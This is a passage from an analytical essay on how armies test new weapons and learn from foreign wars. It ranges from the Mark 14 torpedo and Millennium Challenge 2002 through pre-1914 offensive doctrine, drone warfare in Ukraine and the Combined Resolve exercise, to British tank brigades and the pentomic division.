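The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is a clearer case, because its faults had nothing to do with the enemy. The navy wanted a torpedo that would explode beneath a ship and break its keel, where armour did not protect it. In 1922 its Bureau of Ordnance had the torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, begin work on a better exploder, the device that sets off the warhead. The resulting Mark 6 exploder was meant to go off when it sensed the ship's magnetic field, and it also had a firing pin to set off the warhead if the torpedo struck the hull.

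The station worked in extreme secrecy. It held its first live tests on 26 May 1926, when it fired two torpedoes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. One passed under an old submarine without exploding, and the other sank it. According to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, the navy held no other live test of the exploder before the war. One success in two shots is very weak evidence, because an exploder that works 95 per cent of the time is exactly as likely to produce that result as one that works 5 per cent of the time.

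Submarine crews did fire practice torpedoes in peacetime, but they filled the heads with water so that the torpedoes would float and could be recovered, and set them to run deep to avoid damaging the target ship. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* points out that these shots did not test the warhead or the exploder. A practice shot would have gone the same way whether or not the exploder worked, so it gave no evidence about the exploder.

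When war came in December 1941, the Mark 14 had three separate faults.

| Fault | Cause | When the navy dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| It ran about 10 feet too deep. | A live warhead weighed more than a practice head. | The Bureau confirmed the error on 1 August 1942, and crews received corrected depth settings. |
| It often exploded before reaching the target. | The magnetic part of the exploder was unreliable. | Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines and destroyers to switch it off on 24 June 1943. Submarines in the Southwest Pacific kept it until March 1944. |
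| It often failed to explode on a square hit. | The firing mechanism was too weak to withstand the impact. | The first submarine to carry only modified torpedoes left Pearl Harbor on 30 September 1943. |

Each fault helped hide the others. A captain who aimed his torpedo to pass just below a ship expected the magnetic exploder to set it off. If nothing happened, the torpedo might have run too deep or the exploder might have failed, and either looked like a miss from the submarine. He could set the torpedo to run shallower, but the Bureau later admitted that the exploder was prone to go off early at settings of 12 feet or less. While so many torpedoes were passing under ships or exploding short of them, nobody had much reason to examine the firing pin. Its failure became obvious only after captains switched off the magnetic part and began to rely on direct hits. The U.S. Naval Undersea Museum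 notes that the pin worked on glancing hits, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail.

Submarine commanders solved most of this themselves. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood had a fishing net hung in the water at Albany, in Western Australia, and torpedoes fired at it from 850 yards. The holes were 11 to 15 feet deeper than they should have been. The Naval Submarine League calls this a risk to his career, because the Bureau had not approved the test. The Bureau disputed his results on technical grounds, so he repeated the test and asked the Bureau to run its own, which it eventually did.

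In the summer of 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired eight torpedoes at right angles into a stationary ship of 19,000 tons and failed to sink it. Lockwood's men then fired two live torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii, recovered the one that did not explode and took it apart. They also dropped ten dummy warheads, fitted with real exploders, from 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven failed. If the firing pin had worked 95 per cent of the time, seven or more failures in ten drops would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. So a cheap test that measured the right thing gave overwhelming evidence of the fault without combat.

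The repairs took nearly 22 months from Pearl Harbor. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, blames peacetime economies, secrecy, poor communication between Newport and the fleet, and the Bureau's reluctance to accept good evidence. It adds that many captains secretly switched off the magnetic exploder once they were out of sight of land. That was sensible for the crew, but it must have made the Bureau's evidence worse, because some of its results came from torpedoes it didn't know had been altered.

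The abstract of *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a Montana State University thesis, describes the torpedo as a highly technical, high-risk invention for war. That is a fair excuse for the magnetic part of the exploder, which was new and difficult, but not for the depth error or the weak pin, which were ordinary mechanical faults. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* adds that Japanese torpedoes were reliable, though the American ones were supposedly more sophisticated.

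### Millennium Challenge 2002

It is clear whether a torpedo has exploded, but people can argue for years about who won an exercise. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the armed services to fight together, held an exercise called Millennium Challenge. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, many at computers and others in the field. An American force called Blue was to fight Red, an imaginary power in the Persian Gulf, using new ideas about fast, well-informed operations.

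Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red. He expected Blue to listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. After Blue issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, firing a mass of missiles at the fleet and sending in small boats, some on suicide missions. In the simulation, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers put the ships back into the game. Later they told Red to leave some air-defence equipment where Blue could destroy it, and they stopped Red from firing on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and complained that the exercise had become scripted.

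The organisers had a reasonable defence for bringing the ships back. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a force killed on the first day could either sit idle for the next 13 days or be revived for 13 more days of experiment. The exercise also served many purposes, including giving headquarters practice and having live troops carry out landings, and the attack on the fleet mattered to only some of these purposes. Joint Forces Command denied that anyone had fixed the result. Its commander, General William Kernan, said the simulation had placed the ships closer to shore than they would have been in a real war. If so, Red's victory was weaker evidence than Van Riper's admirers suppose.

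Pace's argument justifies restarting the game but not the later limits on Red. Once the controllers had decided which weapons Red could use and where, Blue was likely to win whether its ideas were good or bad, so its victory was almost no evidence of their quality. In its own report, the command later accepted that the controllers had restricted Red so much that the outcome was scripted. Yet the command also claimed that the exercise had validated its main ideas. It could have kept the training and reported that Red had won the opening battle, with a note about the position of the ships.

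### What makes a test informative

A useful exercise needs an opponent who is free to win. The organisers can still restart the game if they record the first result and let the opponent try something else. The war games at the US Naval War College between the world wars worked roughly this way, and Murray writes that they tested ideas until the ideas failed. Such an opponent does not solve the problem of fear, and a clever one may exploit a quirk of the simulation that would not exist in war. But he will usually find weaknesses that an idea's sponsors would not look for.

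The sponsors also need to say before the test what result would count as failure. If the Bureau of Ordnance had required nine explosions in ten live shots before it ordered the Mark 6 exploder in quantity, one success in two shots would not have been enough. Ten live torpedoes would have been a real expense for a navy short of money, but a small loss compared with almost two years of wasted attacks. Setting the standard early also makes failure harder to excuse. For example, a bomber force that has decided in advance what losses it can bear will find it harder to blame fog for a bad result.

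Finally, people outside the office that built the weapon need to see the test results. Full publication is the best check, because outsiders can then examine how the test was run as well as what it found. But enemies would also learn what doesn't work, so armed forces will always keep some results secret. They can at least share those results with the people who will use the weapon, and with an independent office that can repeat the trial. In 1942 the submarine crews had more reason than anyone to want the truth about their torpedoes, but they had to run their own test by firing them through a fishing net.

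## Why armies discount other countries' wars

A peacetime army can usually get better evidence from another country's war than from its own exercises, without suffering the losses. Exercises tend to leave out much of what happens in a real war, where soldiers panic, supplies run out and the enemy does whatever he likes.

But an officer who dislikes the results of another army's war can always find a reason they don't apply to his own. He can say the ground was unusually open, the troops were badly trained, or the generals were timid. Because no two wars are alike, he can do this without saying anything false. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, therefore separates observations from lessons in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*. For example, "drones destroyed a column of tanks in Ukraine" is an observation. Whether it holds a lesson for the British Army depends on how much British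 tanks would have in common with that column.

### When a difference matters

An army claims an exemption when it says that a foreign result does not apply to it. Some exemptions are valid, but the army has to show that they are. First, it has to state the difference precisely enough to check. "We are better trained" is too vague, but "our aircraft would kill the enemy's drone pilots" can be checked. Second, it has to show how the difference changes the result. For example, lorries move faster on dry ground than in mud, but machine guns kill men in the open on both. Third, it has to test the exemption in an exercise against an opponent who has the foreign weapon and is free to win. Exercises are weak evidence, but an army should not base a war plan on an advantage that fails even in an exercise.

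An officer who doubts that a foreign war applies to him should still learn something from it. Take again the officer who puts the odds at 4 to 1 against a new weapon and would multiply them by 5 after a good result in combat. Suppose the 5 comes from a 75 per cent chance of a good result if the weapon is better and a 15 per cent chance if it is not. He now hears of a good result abroad, but thinks it an even chance that the foreign war was so unlike his own that the result was 50 per cent likely either way. He has to average the two cases:

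- If the weapon is better, the chance of the result is (75 + 50) / 2, or 62.5 per cent.
- If it is not, the chance is (15 + 50) / 2, or 32.5 per cent.

He should therefore multiply his odds by about 1.9, from 0.25 to 0.48. A second foreign war with the same result would raise them to 0.92, a probability of 48 per cent. Two wars that he half distrusts should raise his odds about as much as seven successful exercises in a row. This holds only if he has separate reasons to distrust each war. If his only objection is that neither war involved a strong air force, the second should raise his odds much less.

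### Bloch's forecast

Ivan Bloch, the Polish banker whom an American journalist praised in 1936 for foreseeing the trenches, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. He started from the new rifles, which fired several rounds without reloading, reached much further than the old ones and used a powder that gave off almost no smoke. A man in a trench could now hit several attackers before they reached him, and they might never see where he was. Attackers would have to dig in as well. Armies of millions would then face each other without either side being able to win, and the war would go on until one country ran out of food or money, or had a revolution. Bloch concluded that war between great powers could no longer achieve anything, and he hoped governments would give it up.

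He was right about the trenches, and revolutions did bring down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies. But he badly underestimated how long modern states could feed and pay for a war, and by 1918 armies had learned to break through trench lines. Professional soldiers also had some reason to be wary of a civilian whose military analysis so neatly supported the political conclusion he wanted. But armies could soon check his claims about firepower against three wars.

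### What observers reported before 1914

In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, rifle fire from Boer farmers pinned down British regulars and sometimes broke them. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, describes how French officers argued over whether the war was a small colonial one or a warning about the next European one. It was reasonable at that point to treat it as an exception, because the Boers were unusually good shots who fought on open grassland, and neither side had an army on the European scale.

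The same excuse was much harder to make for the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, in which two large regular armies fought in Manchuria with modern weapons. Foreign observers seldom got permission to watch the fighting itself, but they described an "empty battlefield" on which soldiers had disappeared into trenches and shelters. Battles lasted a week or more, day and night, with heavy losses and no clear result. Machine guns and artillery did much of the killing, cavalry achieved little, and ammunition ran short. At the fortress of Port Arthur, Japanese infantry attacked in waves and died in the barbed wire. Cosson thinks nobody could dismiss the evidence after that.

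But the Japanese had attacked, and they won. Port Arthur surrendered in January 1905, and the Russians, who had mostly fought on the defensive, lost the major land battles. According to Michael Howard's 1984 essay "Men against Fire", European soldiers accepted that modern fire was terrible but concluded that infantry with high enough morale could still get through it, if their country was willing to bear the losses. Howard writes that commanders in 1914 had the Russo-Japanese War in mind more than any other.

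European armies studied the Russo-Japanese War closely but drew the wrong lessons, because they did not separate Japan's victory from its methods. Russia fought at the far end of a single long railway, had hesitant generals, and faced a revolution at home, so Japan may have won in spite of its frontal assaults. The Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 made the lessons less clear. Observers saw fast movement, and French-made guns were decisive when they had enough shells, so an officer who hoped for a short, mobile war could find some support in those campaigns.

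### The cult of the offensive

In France this reading of Manchuria became a doctrine called *offensive à outrance*, meaning attack carried to the extreme. Cosson attributes much of its appeal to the difficulty of training recruits. A law of 1905 cut military service from three years to two and removed the remaining exemptions, so officers had more varied recruits and less time to train them. Modern methods that relied on soldiers' initiative were available, but officers found them complicated and feared losing authority. Teaching men to rush forward with the bayonet was simpler. Supporters also saw the doctrine as a way to avoid getting stuck in trenches, which suggests that they had taken the news from Manchuria seriously.

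Elizabeth Kier argues that short terms of military service pushed French officers towards defence after 1918. Before 1914, they had responded to short service by putting more faith in the attack. Officers seem to have wanted simple methods because service was short, and to have chosen them based on their most recent war.

Two American political scientists gave the best-known explanations of the offensive doctrines in 1984. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Jack Snyder argued that general staffs prefer attack because it suits them as organisations. An army that plans to attack can choose the time and place, and can ask for more money, more standing troops and more freedom from politicians. In France, the doctrine also helped professional officers to resist republicans who wanted to rely on reservists. Stephen Van Evera's article "The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World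 War" argued that leaders who believe attack is easy expect others to attack them and see a great advantage in moving first. Van Evera thought this belief made the crisis of July 1914 much harder to stop.

Howard and other historians replied that the armies had not been blind. Their staffs wrote constantly about how to cross ground under fire, and many armies had good political reasons to attack. Germany faced France and Russia together and feared a long war on two fronts. France had promised Russia a simultaneous offensive. It could not march into Belgium first without risking British support, which left only the difficult ground of Lorraine to attack across.

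This reply works well for strategy, although France had an alternative. In 1911 General Victor Michel, briefly the army's designated commander, addressed the danger of a German advance through Belgium, but his colleagues soon judged his ideas too defensive. The reply is weaker for tactics, because an army that has to attack can still spread its men out and wait for its artillery, as Colonel Philippe Pétain and a few others advised. French officers relied on the French soldier's special fighting spirit to make their army an exception. They could test this belief in annual manoeuvres, but according to Cosson, those took little account of defensive fire. On 22 August 1914 alone, about 27,000 French soldiers died.

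Snyder's theory explains the French case best, because the doctrine protected officers' standing and authority. Japan's victory is a simpler explanation for the wider belief in attack across Europe, because armies with very different politics had all studied the same war and seen the attacker win.

### Ukraine and the case for an exemption

Drones have made movement near the front in Ukraine almost as dangerous as machine guns did in 1914. The Economist's *The dangerous delusion of modern warfare* reports that the belt where troops are under constant threat was once 5 kilometres deep and is now often closer to 30. Each side makes thousands of first-person-view drones a day, and a pilot can use the drone's camera to steer it into a single vehicle or person. In February 2026, Ukrainian troops trying to reach comrades in the town of Myrnohrad could not use vehicles and had to creep through forests,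 which could take weeks.

Drones probably get somewhat too much credit for Russian losses. A Wall Street Journal article, which the Ukrainian site iPress.ua summarised, attributes more than 90 per cent of these losses to drones. But Ukrainian brigades earn points for hits they can prove with drone video, and none for a shell that kills somebody out of sight. They spend the points on new equipment, so they have a strong reason to carefully record the hits they can prove.

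iPress.ua reports that many Western commanders at first saw few lessons for their own forces in the war in Ukraine, because they expected to rely on air superiority and powerful precision weapons. In 2025 Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of Britain's armed forces, told Chinese cadets that Britain would fight quite differently, citing as a model an Israeli operation that destroyed Iran's air defences in a single night. William Owen, an adviser to the British Army, told The Economist that cheap drones would be mostly or completely irrelevant if troops with first-rate Israeli equipment and training fought an opponent of Russia's or Ukraine's standard.

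Salinas and LeVay give the fullest version of this argument in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), though they held nearly the opposite view a year earlier. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated battlefields because the Roman state that had trained good infantry was gone. They argue that Russia failed to combine tanks, infantry and aircraft in 2022 and then settled into fixed positions where drones could pick off its men. Drone crews need safe places to launch from and time to set up, so a fast-moving army with aircraft overhead would drive them off. Drones would still be dangerous to such an army, but much less decisive.

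This argument has considerable merit. Foreign Affairs also notes that neither side has air superiority or has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre since the middle of 2023. Salinas and LeVay name a difference and explain how it would change the result, which is more than most officers did before 1914. But they may have cause and effect the wrong way round. General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, believes that large-scale manoeuvre is now unattainable until robots do the fighting. If drones and other sensors stopped the armies moving, an army cannot count on better movement as a remedy. Salinas and LeVay themselves acknowledge that Western analysts may have judged Russia too quickly.

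### What the war with Iran tested

The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 tested part of the argument for discounting the war in Ukraine. The attackers had the air superiority that Russia lacked and bombed Iran almost at will, but they did not defeat it strategically. According to iPress.ua, that failure shook the confidence of Western commanders who had discounted Ukraine. The United States also could not protect its main bases in the Persian Gulf from Iranian drones and missiles in March and April.

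However, Iran's long-range drones differ from the small ones used to hunt infantry, and the war had no long land front. It showed that controlling the sky at fighter altitude does not stop cheap weapons from getting through lower down. It provides little evidence about whether American aircraft could find and kill hundreds of drone crews hidden in cellars and woods.

### Combined Resolve

The US Army had a chance to test the rest in the spring of 2026 at Combined Resolve, a regular exercise at Hohenfels in Bavaria. Meduza's *WSJ* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says the exercise ran from 9 April to 10 May with about 3,500 American troops. Most came from an armoured brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division. Drone operators from Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis, joined the unit that plays the enemy.

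The Americans had the army's standard jamming and counter-drone equipment. Ukrainian drones still found their vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised, and simulated strikes followed. The brigade lost vehicles so fast that the controllers sent "destroyed" ones back in as new formations to keep the exercise going. As in Millennium Challenge, this was a sensible way to continue training, provided that everyone remembered the first result.

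James Andreasen was the main contact in Kyiv for the exercise and coordinated the Ukrainians' part in it. In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) attributes their success more to a system than to any single drone. Specialised crews talked directly to other units, and everyone saw the same picture of the battle on Delta, a Ukrainian program. He adds that the Ukrainians won despite artificial limits on what they could do. But his team had expected the Americans to lose and believed the army needed a wake-up call. People who want a particular result can design an exercise to produce it, even without meaning to, so this one deserves the same suspicion as one set up to make a new weapon look good.

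In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters*, Captain Allan Watson, who commanded an American company there, disputes press accounts of a rout. His vehicles had to enter the training area through its only gate, with Ukrainian drones already overhead. Within hours the company had spread out and hidden its Bradley fighting vehicles under trees. It then drove through steep gullies instead of along the tracks the Ukrainians were watching. It still lost Bradleys and tanks, but Watson found armour useful, and the drones overhead disappeared when his men went after the operators.

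This supports the idea that troops who move well can disrupt drone crews, but the evidence comes from only one company and its commander. The improvement over the rest of the exercise is weaker evidence, because the Ukrainians changed sides on the sixth day and helped the Americans attack, so the exercise no longer tested whether American armour could advance against them. More encouragingly, an army official said, according to LB.ua (2026), that the army's new mobile brigades, which have the latest equipment and tactics, had performed significantly better.

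Other exercises gave similar results. In Estonia in 2025, Ukrainian operators defeated a force of several thousand that included British and Estonian troops, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*. The organisers had set out to overload the units as quickly as possible. Ukrainian crews also beat Swedish and other NATO troops in the spring of 2026. All exercises have faults, but armies that still claim to be exempt have now failed to show it in several of them.

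| Claimed difference | How it should change the result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | Aircraft destroy drone crews and their supplies | It did not protect American bases from Iran. The war there did not test it against small drones on a land front. |
| Faster movement on the ground | Troops reach drone crews or force them to keep moving | An armoured brigade lost heavily at first, but one company reported some success. |
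| Better jamming | Drones lose contact with their pilots or lose their way | It has beaten some weapons in Ukraine, until both sides began to steer drones through fibre-optic cable. |

### The US Army's drone battalion

Many people saw the army's next decisions as a retreat. In November 2025 it had assigned an infantry battalion of the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Europe to learn from Ukraine's drone forces and pass on the lessons. In August 2026 an official announced that the battalion would go back to being ordinary airborne infantry after the Saber Junction exercise (Military Times, *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*, 2026).

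By then the army had a new acting chief of staff, Christopher LaNeve. *Senators say scrapping specialized Army drone unit ignored the fact* (Toropin and Finley, 2026) reports that in April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed LaNeve's predecessor, Randy George, without explanation. George had made drones a priority. LaNeve ordered the battalion back to its old role, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, George's ally, resigned at the start of September. Three senators and a congressman wrote to ask for the analysis behind the order, which they linked to LaNeve's "back to basics" approach (Office of Senator Shaheen, 2026). They noted that LaNeve had also told soldiers to adapt faster, and that the army had not said where the battalion's expertise would go.

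The army replied that the battalion had always been temporary. In Military Times' *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (2026), Major General Christopher Norrie says that Ukraine and Russia created separate drone forces, while the American army plans to train every unit to use drones. The army wanted attack drones in every squad by the end of September. It had issued 10,000 and was issuing 30,000 more, and officials said the main obstacle was training enough pilots.

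Spreading drones through the whole army is a defensible choice, since Hollenbeck (2026) had warned in February that separate branches for tanks and aircraft had led to poor coordination. But he recommended a small test unit, modelled on the 11th Air Assault Division, which worked out how to use helicopters in the 1960s. The army had a similar test unit and closed it within a year. It may also be training too few operators. Trent Emeneker, a former Pentagon official who oversaw drone projects, says in Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says* that the army trains only dozens a year and needs thousands, though he may be counting only those who complete a full course. Even so, the army has not adopted drones if its squads cannot fly them well. Supply is also a problem, because 40,000 drones would last less than five days at Ukraine's rate of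 use.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, considers the result at Hohenfels unsurprising because the Ukrainians had over four years of practice. He credits the army for holding such an exercise at all, but thinks the danger is that officers will dismiss it as a one-off.

The army is learning from Ukraine in other ways. ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026) described Ukrainians teaching American troops in Germany in September. Small Wars Journal reports that planners of a counter-drone exercise called Operation Clear Horizon judged equipment by its performance in Ukraine instead of by the Pentagon's own tests. Lieutenant General John Raffery, who heads the army's space and missile defence command, told reporters in October that air defenders were probably keener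 than anyone else in the army to learn from Ukraine, according to Digi24's *Armata SUA urmărește atent cum inovează și cum se adaptează Ucraina*. Air defenders also have the most to gain, because every drone attack makes their branch look more important, while tank officers see the same news as a threat to theirs.

### Evolution or revolution

Andreasen published his article in November 2026 because he kept hearing senior leaders say that Americans would "fight differently". He objects to officers using the phrase by reflex as a reason not to change, though he does not deny the differences, and he insists that superior manoeuvre "has to be demonstrated". Curtis Buzzard, a retired lieutenant general who led the American and NATO commands supporting Ukraine, has a similar complaint. *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026) draws on his more than 30 trips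 to Ukraine. According to Andreasen, Buzzard wants armies to write what they see there into doctrine and training, test the changes and repeat the process. Buzzard also points out that Russia is learning from the same battlefield, so an army that waits for settled lessons may face an opponent that has already learned from the war.

Kofman and others doubt that any of this is a revolution. In the article that iPress.ua summarised, he says that people often proclaim revolutions in military affairs but few occur. Gunpowder changed war enormously, yet armies used knights and pikemen alongside it for hundreds of years. General Michael Claesson, Sweden's chief of defence, also calls the change an evolution, but one so fast that people could mistake it for a revolution.

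Earlier predictions about new weapons give armies some reason for caution. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara and Gilli, 2022) collected claims that drones had been a "magic bullet" in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The Turkish TB2, the drone behind much of that excitement, helped Ukraine in the first weeks of the full-scale invasion but then lost much of its value, partly because the Russians learned to jam it. Jamming also cut the hit rate of American Excalibur guided shells from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in a few months.

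Drones have also added to older weapons more than they have replaced them. UA.News' *Britain Must Train Half of Its Infantry to Fight Using Drones* summarises a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre. Infantry lie flat to escape mortar shells, but a drone can easily hit a man lying still. If they run for the trees to escape the drone, the mortar can hit them while they are upright. This is ordinary combined arms with drones added. Yet the change would still be large for a battalion that matched Ukrainian practice. The same report calculates that a British light infantry battalion of 561 people would need about 250 of them, or 45 per cent, to work with drones.

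Whether drones are called a "revolution" matters less than people think. Kofman rejects the word, but he also says that buying drones means nothing without platoons and companies organised to fight with them, and Andreasen would surely agree. They differ from the officers who treat local conditions as a reason to carry on as before. Modern War Institute's *Drones Are Not the Future of War* compares the drone to the machine gun of 1914, a problem that armies eventually solved with the tank. That may well be right, but the solution took years of slaughter, and the armies that suffered most in 1914 had expected spirit and movement to be enough.

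The best recent evidence on how to solve it comes from Ukraine. The Irish Times' *Can Ukraine break the deadlock at the front?* (2026) describes an attack on a village in late August. Ukrainian forces first bombarded the Russian drone positions. Two tanks covered in anti-drone cages then drove up a road with Ukrainian drones flying beside them. The tanks took repeated hits from Russian drones and shelled houses where Russian troops were sheltering, while infantry went around the village. Ukraine says the attack helped it retake about 80 square miles. Jack Watling, a British analyst who has studied these tactics, thinks the units involved now have a method that works. He does not know whether Ukraine can use it widely, because it needs a lot of firepower and Ukraine is short of troops.

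Salinas and LeVay can cite this as support, because tanks moved again once someone had dealt with the drone crews. Andreasen can cite it too, because the two Ukrainian commanders who developed the method spent years experimenting under fire and cleared the way for their tanks largely with drones.

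## When betting on a new weapon makes an army weaker

The American brigade that lost its vehicles to Ukrainian drones at Hohenfels had probably changed too little. An army can also weaken itself by giving up methods that work for a new one that does not yet work. Britain was experimenting with armoured forces in 1927, years before Germany had a tank division, but its tank brigades suffered some heavy defeats in North Africa in 1941 and 1942.

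### Kuo's theory

Kendrick Kuo, an American political scientist, has tried to explain when innovation does harm. As Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes*, the risk is greatest when a state has promised more than it can afford. His doctoral dissertation, *Military Magic*, sets out how the harm comes about:

1. A state takes on more security commitments while its military resources shrink.
2. Senior officers cannot meet the commitments with the forces they have, so they gamble on a radically new capability.
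3. Money is tight, so they pay for it by cutting proven capabilities, before they have clear evidence that the new one works.
4. In war the new capability turns out to be unable to do the job alone, and the loss of the old ones leaves the force vulnerable.
5. Units in combat have to recover the older methods.

The gamble can be rational even when it will probably make the army weaker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army needs a strength of 12 to meet all its commitments and can afford only 10. Reorganising completely around a new weapon has a 30 per cent chance of raising its strength to 14 and a 70 per cent chance of cutting it to 6. The average is 8.4, which is lower than its current strength. But the army is certain to fall short if it keeps its old methods, so a general who has promised to meet every commitment may prefer a 30 per cent chance to none. He would have no reason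 to gamble if the government cut the commitments to those a strength of 10 could meet.

According to the theory, governments are therefore partly to blame, because they set both the commitments and the budget. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre repeats the warning for Australia, where innovation could also look like a way to close the gap between the two without spending more.

One difficulty is that almost any great power can be described as overstretched. Germany in the 1920s had 100,000 soldiers, no tanks and hostile neighbours on both sides, yet Kuo treats its armoured forces as the successful case to compare with Britain's. The comparison works only if overstretch is measured at the time of reorganisation, because Germany formed its armoured divisions after 1933, when money was plentiful. The US Navy was also short of money between the wars and had to plan for a war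 on the far side of the Pacific. It developed aircraft carriers successfully, but kept its battleships while doing so. Cutting a proven capability too early may therefore be more dangerous than being overstretched.

Innovation also has drawbacks for an army with plenty of money. War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation* borrows the idea from business research that loose structures help an organisation invent things but make it less reliable at routine work. An army needs both invention and reliability, and its mistakes kill people. New weapons can also bring new weaknesses. Drones, for example, depend on satellites that an enemy may attack.

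### British tanks in the desert

The Experimental Mechanized Force gathered on Salisbury Plain in 1927. It was a combined-arms force of about fifty medium tanks, with armoured cars and tiny two-man tanks to scout for them, a machine-gun battalion in lorries and half-tracks, and motorised artillery and engineers. Its vehicles moved at awkwardly different speeds, but it did well in exercises against a larger force of infantry and cavalry. The army disbanded it after two seasons, and in the 1930s it experimented instead with a Tank Brigade made up almost entirely of tanks. Percy Hobart, who took over this brigade in 1934, later trained the armoured force in Egypt.

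By 1941 a British armoured brigade usually had three tank regiments, with about 150 tanks between them, and one battalion of motorised infantry. Most of the armoured division's guns belonged to a separate support group, which often fought elsewhere. German commanders kept their anti-tank guns close to their tanks and tried to draw the British onto them. Most British-built tanks carried a gun that in practice fired only solid shot, which was nearly useless against the crew of a hidden anti-tank gun. The tanks needed artillery or infantry to deal with the anti-tank guns, but often had neither nearby.

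They met these guns in three large battles:

- **Operation Battleaxe, June 1941.** The British lost 91 tanks to enemy fire and breakdowns, and the Germans lost 12. The Germans held the battlefield, so they could repair most of their damaged tanks.
- **Operation Crusader, November 1941.** The 7th Armoured Brigade started with about 140 tanks and had about 10 left four days later. The British nevertheless won after several more weeks of fighting, and relieved the besieged port of Tobruk.
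- **Gazala, May and June 1942.** The British had about 850 tanks, against 560 German and Italian ones. They attacked with a brigade or two at a time and lost most of them. Tobruk then surrendered with about 33,000 men.

Christopher Tuck, who teaches strategy at King's College London, writes that Kuo considers British doctrine radical and forward-looking but thinks it put too much weight on tanks and too little on combined arms (Tuck 2023). The end of the campaign supports Kuo's view. When the Germans attacked at Alam Halfa in August 1942, Bernard Montgomery stopped them by keeping his tanks in prepared positions among anti-tank guns and massed artillery, and he refused to chase them. His approach had more in common with the careful battles of 1918 than with the exercises on Salisbury Plain.

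But all-tank brigades explain only part of the British losses. About two-thirds of the tanks lost in Battleaxe were slow, heavily armoured ones built to support infantry. By Gazala, the British had given their armoured divisions more infantry and guns, yet they lost more heavily than before. Their commanders still had trouble bringing tanks, infantry and guns together in time.

The British case also fits one part of Kuo's theory badly. Britain spent little on tanks for most of the interwar years and had not given up its infantry and artillery to pay for them. Its army in Egypt had infantry and good artillery. The tank brigades lacked support because of how the army had organised and trained them, which would have been much cheaper to fix than a shortage of guns.

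Searle blames decisions made after 1935. The army suppressed the manual *Tank Training* that year, and it chose to mechanise its cavalry regiments rather than expand the Royal Tank Corps, which had the most experience. He thinks false assumptions followed about tank design, tactics and the future battlefield. In his account, Britain's mistake was abandoning a sound programme rather than innovating too boldly.

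The fighting in November 1941 gives both Searle and Kuo some support. On the second day of Crusader, the 22nd Armoured Brigade, three part-time cavalry regiments new to the desert, attacked an Italian position at Bir el Gubi with very little artillery or infantry and lost about 40 tanks. Searle would expect this of hurriedly converted cavalry. But two days later the 6th Royal Tank Regiment, a battalion of the old Tank Corps, lost most of its tanks to German guns near Sidi Rezegh, so experienced tank soldiers were making much the same mistake as former cavalrymen. Searle better explains how Britain went from the mixed force of 1927 to the brigades of 1941, because excessive boldness does not easily explain why the army disbanded its best experiment. Kuo is right that the earlier enthusiasm for tanks also did damage, because Hobart and others had taught that tanks could do most of the fighting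 themselves.

### The pentomic division

The US Army of the 1950s fits Kuo's theory more closely. President Dwight Eisenhower cut it from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 by the end of the decade and relied on nuclear weapons, while the United States promised to defend more allies. The Hill's *The fine line between military innovation and empty promises* (2023) quotes the chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, as saying in 1956 that the army was "burning its military textbooks" to make room for the new. The historian Brian McAllister Linn describes a "siege mentality" in which the army came to want change for its own sake.

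Taylor's planners expected both sides to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. One such weapon could destroy a regiment gathered in one place, so units had to spread out, come together quickly to attack and then spread out again. The traditional infantry division had about 17,500 men in three regiments, each divided into three battalions. The new one had about 13,700 men and its own nuclear rockets. It replaced the regiments and battalions with five battle groups of five companies each, hence the name "pentomic". If the enemy destroyed one battle group, the division could go on fighting with the other four.

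The design made units very hard to control. A colonel commanding a battle group had to direct five rifle companies, a mortar battery and any tanks lent to him, with no battalion commanders under him. He was also supposed to spread these units over more ground than his radios could reliably cover. Lieutenant colonels had few units left to command, so an officer might lead a company as a captain and not command troops again until he had a whole battle group. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer 2025) says the groups were too small for prolonged combat and their command posts too fragmented to direct moving units.

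In 1961 the army approved a replacement, the ROAD division, and had converted its divisions by 1964. The ROAD division had three brigade headquarters, and the divisional commander could give each whatever mix of infantry and tank battalions a task required. It could fight with or without nuclear weapons. *Military Magic* compares the two designs. As the theory would predict, the army's budget was growing again under President Kennedy when it adopted the second. But the designers of the ROAD division could also learn from the pentomic division, which may have mattered as much as the growing budget.

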